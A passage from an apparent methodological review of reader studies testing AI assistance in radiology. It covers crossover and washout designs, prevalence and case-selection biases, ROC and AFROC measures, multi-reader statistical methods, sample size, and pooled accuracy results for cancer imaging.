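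Some studies still confuse concurrent reading with second reading. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, six radiologists read every case without software and then re-evaluated it with software. The paper calls the software a concurrent reader, but the radiologists had already formed an opinion, so the results apply to second reading. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a study of colon CT, arranged its readings better. Its experienced readers interpreted each case without software, with concurrent software, and with software as a second reader, in random order and at least a month apart.

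### Two sessions with a gap between them

A crossover design puts the assisted and unassisted readings in separate sessions. The investigators divide the cases at random into two groups and reverse the conditions between sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A cases** | Without AI | With AI |
| **Group B cases** | With AI | Without AI |

Reversing the order of the readings for one group controls for practice. Suppose AI raises sensitivity by five points, and practice with the workstation and rating scale adds four points in the second session. The measured gain is nine points for group A, which uses AI in the second session, and one point for group B, which uses it in the first. The average is five points, the true effect of the AI.

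If every reader worked without AI first, the study would report nine points. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, published in 2025, has this weakness because its four readers interpreted all the mammograms without AI, then with AI six weeks later. The eight readers in *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* read half the cases with AI and half without in each session. The investigators balanced the order of the two modes and shuffled the cases for each reader.

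Reversing the order does not remove every effect of the first session. A reader who learns from the software's marks where cancers are easily missed may search better without it later. This would improve the unassisted readings in session 2 and make the software look less useful than it is.

The other concern is that radiologists may remember cases from an earlier session. They may repeat their earlier rating, which hides a real effect of the AI, or recall a mark that the AI made. The gap between sessions, called the washout, is meant to let these memories fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, says longer may be advisable, and asks manufacturers for supporting data if they choose a different interval. Four weeks is a convention, and radiologists may remember striking images for longer.

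A washout period cannot work if investigators remind readers of their first answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents waited four weeks and then saw their original categories and confidence scores beside the AI's output. The paper rightly describes its results as reassessment rather than independent assisted reading.

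A crossover design also takes more time than a sequential one, and its results are noisier because radiologists rate the same image differently on different days. It is still worth using for concurrent products, since only a separate session lets the reader start with the AI's output on the screen.

### Different cases with and without AI

If investigators show each reader a case only once, neither memory of the case nor a second look at it can affect the results. One radiologist reads half the cases alone and the other half with AI, and a colleague reads them with the halves swapped. Practice can still affect the results if the assisted cases always come last, so the order has to vary.

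One half of the cases may still be easier than the other. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of the cancers in one half and 70% in the other, with or without AI. If the easier half is read with AI, software that has no effect will appear to raise sensitivity by ten percentage points. Random allocation makes such a difference less likely, and swapping the halves between readers balances it across the group. However, each reader's result still mixes the effect of AI with the difficulty of the cases, so the study needs more readers.

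If different readers interpret cases with and without AI, differences in their skill also affect the comparison. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, warns that such studies need more readers, cases and readings. (In a multi-reader multi-case, or MRMC, study, several readers interpret many cases.) Using different readers for the two conditions is uncommon in research on AI support. In the 2026 review *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which covers lung nodules on CT, every included study had the same readers interpret the same cases with and without AI.

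A large case set can also be divided among readers, with each reading their share both with and without AI. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, each of 18 experienced readers read only 15 or 16 of the 188 cases, twice, at least four weeks apart. This saves readers time, but they still need a washout period between readings. It also leaves too few cases to assess readers individually, for which Gallas suggests at least 20 cases with the disease and 20 without.

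### What cancer studies have done

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 multi-reader studies of AI support on chest X-rays, CT and MRI.

| Protection against re-reading bias | Studies |
|---|---|
| Washout, from one week to six months | 24 |
| No washout: readers revised their first answer after seeing the AI's output | 4 |
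| Random allocation, so that readers did not see the same data twice | 2 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The range is even wider than the review's summary suggests, since its list of studies includes one with a gap of two to six hours. The four studies without a washout used a sequential design, which does not need one, so the lack of a washout alone does not weaken their results. The four that did not report any protection are more troubling, because nobody can tell how much of their gain came from memory or practice. Zhao and colleagues used a standard checklist for comparative accuracy studies and found some concern about bias in 17 of the 34 studies.

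Zhao and colleagues found that an average of 49% of the cases in these studies had cancer, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Some of the studies were of patients with known tumours, among whom cancer is common anyway.

### Does it matter that half the cases have cancer?

Adding diseased cases to a test set, called enrichment, is usually unavoidable. Without it, each reader in a mammography screening study would have to interpret about 10,000 examinations to see 60 cancers. But readers who notice that cancer is common in the test set may call more cases positive, which is known as the prevalence effect.

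The FDA and the Medical University of South Carolina tested this in a project called VIPER, which compared film with digital mammography and did not involve AI. Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, describe five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists. The images came from DMIST, a large clinical trial of digital mammography, and were all of women with dense breasts. For each case, the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman and then gave a score from 0 to 100 within that decision. In three of the studies, most of the healthy women had originally had normal results, as in ordinary screening. These are the results for digital mammography:

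| Share of cases with cancer | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.70 | 68% | 61% |
| 27% | 0.72 | 72% | 59% |
| 46% | 0.71 | 75% | 53% |
| DMIST trial: 0.8% | 0.78 | 57% | 91% |

Across the three VIPER studies, the AUC changed by at most 0.02, while sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The pattern was the same with film. The radiologists ranked the cases about equally well but applied a more lenient threshold.

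This is a sensible response to higher prevalence. There are about 8.4 healthy patients for every diseased one at a prevalence of 11%, and 1.2 at 46%, so β in the formula for expected utility falls by a factor of seven, which lowers the best threshold. The actual shift was modest. Gallas and colleagues had told the radiologists roughly what mix of cases to expect, so readers who have to guess might respond differently.

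The stable AUC is a good reason to prefer ROC analysis in enriched studies, although earlier evidence is mixed. Gallas and colleagues cite one study of blood clots in the lung in which AUC differed between prevalences of 20% and 60%. But the type of healthy case matters more than the number. In VIPER's other two studies, nearly all the healthy women had originally been recalled for more imaging, and the AUC for digital mammography was only 0.65 and 0.63.

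An AUC that is stable across prevalence levels can still differ from the clinical result. In DMIST, digital mammography had an AUC 0.10 higher than film for women with dense breasts. VIPER found no such advantage at any prevalence. Gallas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different image processing and statistical methods.

Enrichment can seriously distort the apparent effect of AI on sensitivity and specificity. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, and had three breast radiologists share the work of double reading them. The investigators did not reveal the share of cancers. They also had the results of the original screening:

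| Reading of the same mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched study with AI | 75% | 86% |

On these figures, AI lowers sensitivity by six points and raises specificity by 19. A 19-point gain is impossible in ordinary screening, where specificity is already 98%. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, which probably made the radiologists shift back towards the threshold they would use there.

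Prevalence may not explain the whole difference between the study and the original screening. The study radiologists had no information about symptoms or earlier biopsies, and they knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, a common problem called the laboratory effect. They also always read without AI first. Still, the study shows why a change in specificity in an enriched test poorly predicts the change in a clinic.

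### Cases that favour the software

The choice of diseased cases can bias even the AUC. Suppose radiologists find 80 of every 100 cancers in practice, and software helps them find half of the other 20, a gain of ten percentage points. Investigators then build a test set in which radiologists originally missed half the cancers. If readers working alone find all the cancers that were originally found and none that were missed, they score 50% alone and 75% with the software, a gain of 25 points. Real readers would find some of the previously missed cancers unaided, so the exaggeration would be smaller.

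Some test sets include many difficult cases. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, 40 of the 120 cases had a cancer that the original screening had missed. The FDA allows investigators to add difficult cases and encourages it because this shows how software performs where help is most needed and lets a study use fewer cases. However, a gain measured on such a set applies to difficult cases, not to the average patient.

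The FDA advises against choosing cases by how well the software performs on them. Suppose the software in the example marks half of all cancers, including half of those that radiologists miss. If the investigators drop every cancer it does not mark, 50 remain. Radiologists find 40 of these without the software and all 50 with it. The gain doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points because the study no longer includes any cancers that the software misses.

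Developers can produce a similar bias unintentionally. If the software learned from the test cases, its marks will be more accurate on them than on new cases. If a company tries ten versions on the same 300 images and keeps the best one, that version's score will be partly luck, even if the training cases were separate. The FDA therefore discourages reusing test cases. Companies that reuse them should limit how often each case is used, log all access, and show developers only summary results.

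### When experts decide the truth

In the review by Zhao and colleagues, 12 of the 34 studies used expert consensus as the reference standard, and one used the judgment of a single senior radiologist. Experts can miss the same faint lesions as the readers. If the software marks a real nodule that the experts missed, the study counts a false positive against any reader who accepts the mark, and so underestimates the benefit of AI.

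The bias can also favour the software. If its developers trained it on the judgements of similar experts, it may have learned their mistakes, and a reader who follows it will agree with the panel more often without being right more often. Showing the panel the software's marks before it decides would create the same bias more directly. Obuchowski and colleagues' experts could see other scans or test results but not the marks, which is better. The FDA adds that the experts who decide the correct answers should not also be readers in the study.

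Biopsy is more reliable than a panel, but an analysis restricted to people who had a biopsy leaves out most patients in whom nobody suspected disease, so its estimates of both sensitivity and specificity can be wrong.

### Right patient, wrong spot

A rating for the whole case can be correct for the wrong reason. For example, a reader may overlook a nodule in the left lung on a chest X-ray but still give the case a high rating because of a harmless shadow on the right. An ordinary ROC analysis counts this as a success. The error may not hurt the patient if the next step is a CT scan of the whole chest, but a biopsy of the wrong spot could miss a cancer.

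Location-based methods ask readers to mark each suspicious spot and rate it. A mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real lesion, under a rule that the investigators should fix in advance. Here are four invented images:

| Image | Truth | Reader's mark | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One nodule | The nodule | 70 |
| 2 | One nodule | A rib shadow | 80 |
| 3 | Healthy | None | None |
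| 4 | Healthy | A blood vessel | 50 |

If each image is given the rating of its mark, both diseased images rank above both healthy ones, so the AUC is 1 even though the reader found only one of the two nodules.

The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image. With a threshold of 50, this reader finds half the nodules and makes 0.5 false marks per image. A reader can make any number of false marks on one image, so the horizontal axis has no natural end, and the area under the curve depends on where investigators cut the axis off.

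The alternative free-response ROC (AFROC) curve solves this by plotting the share of lesions found against the share of healthy images with at least one false mark. Both axes now run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the chance that a random lesion is rated higher than the most suspicious false mark on a random healthy image. Unmarked lesions and unmarked healthy images share the lowest rank, and ties count as half.

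In the example, the nodule rated 70 ranks above both healthy images and scores 2. The unmarked nodule ties with image 3 and ranks below image 4, so it scores 0.5. The AFROC area is 2.5/4, or 0.625. If AI leads the reader to move the mark on image 2 from the rib to the nodule and keep the rating of 80, the AFROC area rises to 1. The ordinary AUC is already 1, so it cannot reflect the improvement.

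The AFROC area and the AUC are not interchangeable. A reader who marks every healthy image and no lesions has an AFROC area of 0, so an area of 0.5 does not represent guessing as it does for the AUC. This version of the AFROC also excludes false marks on diseased images.

Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader on the Lung Nodule*, used both measures. Nine radiologists and six other physicians read 300 chest X-rays, 147 of them with nodules, from 40 US hospitals. They read each image without AI and then immediately again with it. Five thoracic radiologists had established where the nodules were, using a follow-up CT scan or X-ray for every patient.

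| Average of 15 readers | Without AI | With AI | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFROC area | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Case-level AUC | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Case-level sensitivity | 72.8% | 83.5% | 6.8 to 14.6 points |
| Case-level specificity | 71.1% | 72.0% | −0.8 to 2.6 points |

The AFROC area rose by about as much as the AUC, which is good evidence that readers located more nodules correctly. If AI had mainly led readers to suspect the right patients but mark the wrong locations, the AFROC area would have risen much less than the AUC. Because the design was sequential, we can't tell how many of those nodules readers would have found by looking a second time without AI.

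## How are many readers combined and the difference tested?

Ten radiologists who each read 100 cases produce 1,000 readings, but these contain much less information than 1,000 independent observations. Small lesions are hard for everyone to see, so readers tend to miss the same ones. Some readers are also better than others across the whole set. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, call this clustering and explain that ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

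Suppose all 100 cases have cancer and the readers find 80% of them on average. If the 1,000 readings were independent, the standard error of that figure would be 1.3 percentage points. If every reader missed the same 20 cancers, nine of the readers would add nothing, and the standard error would be 4 points, as it is for a single reader. If the correlation between two readers' results on the same case is 0.5, the readings are worth

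1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182

independent observations, and the standard error is 3.0 points. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of readers would be worth only 200 observations, because the study still has only 100 patients.

### New readers as well as new cases

A hospital considering an AI product wants to know how its own radiologists would perform with it on its own patients, but neither those radiologists nor those patients took part in the study. Investigators therefore usually treat both readers and cases as random, meaning as samples from larger populations.

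Suppose AI raises one radiologist's AUC by 0.10 and leaves another's unchanged. With 10,000 cases, investigators could measure both effects almost exactly but would still know little about what a third radiologist would gain. Only more readers can reduce that uncertainty. The results also apply only to radiologists similar to those in the study, so investigators can learn little about generalists by studying breast specialists, however many take part.

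### The Obuchowski–Rockette method

The most widely used analyses go back to two methods from the 1990s. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe their current form. The method that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995 starts with one AUC, empirical or fitted, for each reader in each condition. It treats each AUC as a sum:

AUC = overall mean + effect of the condition + reader's skill + reader's own response to the condition + error

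The error comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's inconsistency from day to day. Because all readers see the same cases, their errors are correlated, and the method allows for three covariances:

| | Same condition | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same reader** | Error variance | Cov1 |
| **Different readers** | Cov2 | Cov3 |

If the case set suits a reader, that reader's AUC will probably be too high both with and without AI. Cov1 measures this shared error, which cancels out when the two AUCs are compared and so makes the comparison more precise. Cov2 and Cov3 measure the error that different readers share, Cov2 when they work in the same condition and Cov3 when they work in different ones. Cov2 should be at least as large as Cov3, since readers in the same condition have more in common. Assisted readers, for example, all see the same AI output. If the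 software happens to do well on these 100 cases, all their AUCs will rise together, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

To estimate the covariances, a program can remove one case at a time, recalculate every AUC, and measure how the AUCs move together. This procedure is called the jackknife. The test statistic is then

F = MS(T)/[MS(TR) + max(J(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]

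where J is the number of readers, T stands for the test or reading condition, and R for the reader. With two conditions, the mean square MS(T) is J/2 times the square of the average change in AUC. MS(TR) measures how much readers differ in their changes. It is the sum of the squared deviations from the average change, divided by 2(J − 1). The second term in the denominator adds the luck that readers share. Its estimate can fall below zero by chance, and the formula then replaces it with zero.

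A large F means that the average change is large compared with its uncertainty. To turn F into a P value, investigators need two numbers of degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information lies behind the numerator and the denominator. The first is 1 for two conditions. Hillis derived the second, which improved the original method:

df = [MS(TR) + max(J(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]²/[MS(TR)²/(J − 1)]

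### A worked example

Suppose the AUCs of five readers change by +0.05, +0.03, +0.01, +0.04 and −0.01 with AI, and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.00003.

- The average change is 0.024, so MS(T) = 2.5 × 0.024² = 0.00144.
- The squared deviations from 0.024 add up to 0.00232, so MS(TR) = 0.00232/8 = 0.00029.
- The denominator is 0.00029 + 5 × 0.00003 = 0.00044, so F = 0.00144/0.00044, or about 3.3.
- The degrees of freedom are 0.00044²/(0.00029²/4), or about 9.

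With 1 and 9 degrees of freedom, P is about 0.10. Four of the five readers improved, but the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.006 to 0.054, so the data are also compatible with a very small loss.

### The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had published a different method in 1992. It also removes one case at a time, but it turns the results into a "pseudovalue" for each case, reader and condition:

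pseudovalue = n × (AUC from all n cases) − (n − 1) × (AUC without this case)

If a reader's AUC is 0.860 with all 100 cases and 0.858 without one of them, that case has a pseudovalue of 100 × 0.860 − 99 × 0.858, or 1.058. A value above the average of 0.860 means the case raised the reader's AUC. The method then applies an ordinary analysis of variance to the pseudovalues, with condition, reader and case as the three factors.

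The two methods give the same result when three requirements are met: every reader reads every case both with and without assistance, both methods estimate the AUC in the same way, and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis estimates covariances with the jackknife. Hillis and Schartz prefer the Obuchowski–Rockette method because its quantities are easier to interpret and it has a firmer statistical foundation. It also allows other ways of estimating the covariances and covers designs in which readers see different cases. Either method can test sensitivity, specificity or a partial area instead of the full AUC.

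### Treating readers as fixed

An analysis with fixed readers asks whether these particular readers would improve on new cases. It ignores the possibility that other radiologists respond differently to AI, so its P value is often smaller. The test statistic becomes

χ² = MS(T)/[error variance − Cov1 + (J − 1) × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

Suppose the error variance in the worked example is 0.00043 and Cov1 is 0.00020. The denominator is then 0.00035, χ² is 4.1, and P is 0.04. The same five changes are statistically significant when readers are treated as fixed but not when they are treated as random. If a manufacturer reported only the fixed-reader result, its claim would apply only to those five readers.

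The analysis can instead treat the cases as fixed and test whether new readers would improve on these same cases. A paired t-test on the five readers' changes then gives P = 0.09. This test leaves out the chance variation that readers share because they read the same cases, so it cannot support a claim about other patients.

Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers, and preferably more, to draw conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they recommend treating readers as fixed and the study as a first step. A fixed-reader analysis could also suit a small department that only wants to know whether its own three radiologists benefit. In every case, they want investigators to say which populations the conclusions cover and why, and report that this information is too often missing.

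### Why one pooled curve misleads

Combining all the ratings into a single ROC curve would avoid these formulas, but it gives a wrong answer when readers use the rating scale differently. Suppose one reader rates every healthy case 60 and every diseased case 80, while another rates them 20 and 40. Each reader separates the two groups perfectly and has an AUC of 1. In the pooled ratings, however, the second reader's diseased cases rank below the first reader's healthy ones. A quarter of the pairs of diseased and healthy cases are therefore in the wrong order, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

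This matters for AI support because software that displays a score may lead readers to use the scale in the same way. If both readers rated healthy cases 30 and diseased cases 70 with AI, the pooled AUC would rise from 0.75 to 1, although neither reader had become better at distinguishing the two groups. Averaging the readers' individual AUCs avoids this error because each AUC is calculated from only one reader's ratings.

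### Why the average reader looks worse than the readers

Many studies record only yes-or-no decisions and average the readers' sensitivities and specificities. The averaged point usually understates how well the readers discriminate, because the average of two points on an outward-bending (concave) ROC curve lies on the straight line between them, which runs below the curve.

In this example, two readers discriminate as well as the unassisted radiologist in the earlier comparison of products A and B, each with a separation of 1.5 and an AUC of 0.856. One has a strict threshold and the other a lenient one. The AI, working alone, has a smaller separation of 1.3 and an AUC of 0.821.

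| | False positive fraction | Sensitivity | AI's sensitivity at the same false positive fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict reader** | 7% | 50% | 42% |
| **Lenient reader** | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| **Average of the two** | 28% | 72% | 77% |

The AI is worse than either reader but appears better than the "average reader". At a false positive fraction of 28%, each reader would have a sensitivity of 82%.

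Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this error has biased well-known comparisons in favour of AI. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people to AI used such averages or measures derived from them. They instead propose a method from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. It treats each reader as a study and fits a summary ROC curve through the readers' operating points.

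In a study of skin cancer, the average point for 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, but the area under their summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI. Judging by the shape of the AI's curve, only four of the 22 did worse than their supposed average. A pneumonia program's developers had reported that it was significantly better than four radiologists. The areas were 0.77 for the program and 0.73 for the radiologists. The radiologists' 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, so the evidence for a difference was weak.

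These reanalyses convincingly show that the average point is a poor benchmark, but their estimates of the area under the curve are less certain. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the operating points off published graphs. Standard meta-analysis also assumes that each study has different patients, whereas readers in a multi-reader study usually assess the same ones. The interval of 0.96 to 0.98 for the dermatologists is therefore probably too narrow.

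Averaging can also distort a comparison of readers with and without AI. Suppose AI leads the strict and the lenient reader to adopt the same threshold, halfway between their old ones, without improving their discrimination. Each reader now has a sensitivity and a specificity of 77%, compared with averages of 72% before. Both averages rose only because the readers' thresholds became more alike, although such a rise would normally look like clear evidence of better accuracy. Reporting each reader's operating points would reveal this.

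### How many readers and cases?

The required sample size depends on the improvement investigators want to detect, the significance level, and the power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Most studies aim for a power of at least 80%. The sample size also depends on how differently readers respond to AI, how large their errors are, and how strongly those errors are correlated. Differences in skill between readers do not affect it when the same readers work in both conditions, because each reader is compared with themselves.

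Additional cases reduce the errors, and additional readers average out the differences in response. With the values assumed in the worked example, the standard error of the average change in AUC would be:

| Readers | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As in the example | 0.013 |
| 5 | Twice as many | 0.010 |
| 10 | As in the example | 0.011 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | As in the example | 0.008 |

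More readers can't fully make up for too few cases, nor can more cases fully make up for too few readers. Hillis and Schartz show this with data from five radiologists who read two kinds of MRI scan of 114 patients, looking for a tear in the wall of the aorta. They calculate how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. If readers and cases are both treated as random, the study needs 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. If the five readers are treated as fixed, 126 cases are enough, so extending the conclusion to other radiologists requires 87 more cases.

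These figures assume the same ratio of diseased to healthy patients as in the MRI study, and they depend heavily on the covariances. The difference between the correlations behind Cov2 and Cov3 was 0.131 in that study, but no more than 0.014 in 20 earlier comparisons, which all used the same 529 cases. An estimate taken from the wrong study could therefore be off by a factor of nearly ten. Hillis and Schartz recommend taking the values from a pilot study or similar earlier research, but they regret that publications rarely list them.

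They generally recommend designing the study to detect the smallest improvement that would matter clinically. Using the gain from a pilot study is riskier. If the pilot showed a gain of 0.08 but the true gain is 0.04, a study designed to detect 0.08 will probably miss the true gain.

Some studies justify their size in other ways. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore with 17 readers and 500 cases, calculated how wide the confidence interval for a single reader's AUC could be and cited advice to use at least four readers. Its reader and case counts are both large for this field. But the precision of one reader's AUC doesn't establish the study's power to detect a change with AI, and four readers is a minimum for generalizing, not the result of a sample size calculation.

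### What studies leave out

Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed 51 multi-reader imaging studies, most of them published between 2010 and 2012. They covered imaging tests in general, including some detection software. Many reports lacked information that is necessary to judge the result:

| Missing or unclear | Studies, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the confidence scores | 48 |
| ROC curve with its underlying data points | 47 |
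| Method of fitting the curve | 31 |
| Whether readers knew the share of diseased cases | 28 |
| Any ROC curve at all | 21 |
| Results for individual readers | 13 |

Only four studies gave enough information to judge how much of the curve was extrapolated, and in two of those the extrapolation was unreasonable by the reviewers' definition. In five studies, results in the abstract, text or curves appeared to contradict one another. The review found studies through their citations of specialist statistical papers, so research in general may have been worse.

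Results were often poorly interpreted too. About 20 studies found no significant change in AUC. Some suggested that they had too few cases, and 16 presented the result as showing that the two tests were equivalent. Too few cases is a plausible explanation because many studies were small, but it is not evidence that the test works. The median study had six readers, 48 diseased patients and 38 healthy ones, while the MRI example would require 170 cases with six readers.

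To claim equivalence, researchers must choose beforehand a margin within which a difference would not matter. With a margin of 0.03, the study in the worked example would show that assisted reading is not meaningfully worse than unassisted reading, since the confidence interval for the difference goes no lower than −0.006. It would not show that the two are equivalent, because the gain could be larger than 0.03.

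Newer studies of AI support have similar problems. In Zhao and colleagues' review of AI-assisted cancer diagnosis, which covers research up to early 2024, the median number of readers was 5.5, and some studies had gaps in their descriptions of methods when assessed against a checklist for AI imaging studies. These problems also affect later research. Neither paired results nor within-reader correlations were available for any of the seven lung nodule studies in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*. Its analysis therefore could not fully account for clustering, and the paper states that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

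Some studies nevertheless use suitable methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) applied the Obuchowski–Rockette method with random readers and cases. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (2025) used the unified version of the two methods for AUC, sensitivity and specificity. However, it used the Mann-Whitney test for percentage accuracy, confidence and reading time, and that test does not account for readings that share a reader or a case.

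*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) assessed 16 reporting guidelines and recommended four for use without changes, including the 2024 update of CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging. It found that no single imaging guideline covers everything from developing a model to monitoring it in practice. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy across medicine, but according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

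Guidance specific to multi-reader studies of AI support is still in preparation. The COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes a project, running from June 2026 to July 2028, to agree on a core set of outcomes for these studies and write practical advice on designing them. Its organizers consider diagnostic accuracy necessary but insufficient, because two equally accurate products can influence clinicians' behaviour differently and pose different risks to patients.

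## How much have radiologists improved with AI in reader studies?

Zhao and colleagues produced the broadest estimate for cancer imaging by pooling 23 of the 34 multi-reader studies in their review. With AI, clinicians' average sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and their average specificity from 82% to 87%. Among 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, they would find 12 more cancers and raise five fewer false alarms. Because both measures improved, a change of threshold along a single ROC curve cannot explain the result.

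Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies behind these averages, including serious concerns about four. They also describe the overall difference as not statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap slightly, at 58 to 74% without AI and 71 to 88% with it. Comparing these intervals is probably too cautious, because the same readers usually worked both with and without AI, and analyzing each reader's change would be more precise. Only two studies published the confidence intervals needed for that analysis.

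### What does a summary ROC curve pool?

Each point on a summary ROC curve represents a whole study instead of one reader's threshold. It shows the study's sensitivity and specificity either with or without AI, averaged over readers where necessary. The statistical model converts these values to log odds and assumes that the true values across studies follow two related normal distributions, whose means give the pooled sensitivity and specificity. If studies with higher sensitivity tend to have lower specificity, the model treats this as the usual effect of varying the threshold, and the curve follows that trade-off.

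Besides threshold, the studies differ in cancer type, scanner, software and readers' level of skill. Only one of the pooled studies stated its threshold, so Zhao and colleagues warn that their averages correspond to an "unspecified mix of thresholds". The averages therefore don't describe a threshold that a clinic could ask its radiologists to use.

A summary plot usually has a confidence region around its central point, showing where the average of all such studies probably lies, and a prediction region, showing where the next study would probably fall. The prediction regions were wide, and they are more relevant to a hospital, which is more like the next study than like the average. But even the prediction regions are for another laboratory study, in which about half the patients would have cancer.

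The averages also hide large differences between types of imaging:

| Pooled studies | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, lung cancer (7) | 55%, 62% | 90%, 91% |
| CT, lung cancer (4) | 78%, 89% | 72%, 77% |
| CT, all cancers (11) | 73%, 84% | 74%, 84% |
| MRI, all cancers (5) | 71%, 87% | 78%, 80% |

Radiologists' sensitivity rose by 12 points overall with AI, but most of the studies behind that figure used CT or MRI. In the X-ray studies the gain was seven points, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital considering chest X-ray software.

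### Mammography and breast ultrasound

None of the studies in the review used mammography, so evidence about breast screening has to come from elsewhere. In an early study, *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020), led by Serena Pacilè of the software company Therapixel, fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms in a crossover design. Ridley's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography* reports that with AI, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.797 (P = 0.035) and sensitivity from 65.8% to 69.1% (P = 0.021). Specificity was 72.5% without AI and 73.5% with it, a difference well within chance, which suggests that the readers' threshold hardly changed.

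In the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 readers read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read every case first without AI, and again a month later with heat maps and risk scores from the AI system FxMammo.

| Readers | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI | Change in AUC (95% confidence interval) |
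|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9%, 61.6% | 94.6%, 96.3% | +0.008 (−0.011 to 0.027) |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4%, 64.1% | 96.7%, 96.7% | +0.027 (−0.014 to 0.068) |
| 4 consultants | 68.5%, 70.5% | 96.0%, 97.0% | 0 to +0.01, depending on breast density |

Both groups of residents found significantly more cancers with AI without raising more false alarms, so their operating points moved up rather than along the same ROC curve. This supports the abstract's conclusion that AI significantly improved the residents' performance, as measured by their decisions. The study does not establish that their ROC curves rose, because both confidence intervals for the change in AUC include zero.

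The two findings are compatible because, with only four senior residents, an analysis that allows for differences between readers gives a wide confidence interval, and a real gain of 0.03 could easily miss significance. Practice may also have contributed to the extra detections, since every reader used AI in the second round. The methods describe the malignancy score as a yes-or-no entry, which would give junior residents an unassisted AUC of (0.569 + 0.946)/2, or 0.76. The published value is 0.84, so it must come from a finer rating scale, which the paper does not describe.

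*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports the opposite pattern. With AI, six radiologists' pooled AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.013 to 0.050). Sensitivity rose from 94.2% to 96.3% and specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, but neither change was significant. The study provides good evidence that the radiologists ranked cases better with AI, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions about whom to recall.

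### MRI of the prostate and brain

Two studies of AI assistance in reading prostate MRI disagree. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries for *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They divided readers and cases into six groups, so that 8 to 11 readers assessed each set of 60 examinations in a crossover design. Their results below come from the abstract, as reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, and from Consultant360, which quotes their conclusion that the AUC improved significantly. The other study is *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026). Both studies used PI-RADS, a five-category scale of suspicion, and the figures count category 3 or higher as positive.

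Two brain-imaging studies found larger gains. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) asked 11 consultant radiologists to predict from scans taken without contrast dye whether any tumour would light up after the dye was given. Each radiologist read 100 cases, drawn from 564 patients, in a randomized crossover. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026), five readers looked for strokes that are hard to see. Their pooled readings included 170 with a stroke and 80 without, which would correspond to 34 and 16 patients if all five readers saw every case.

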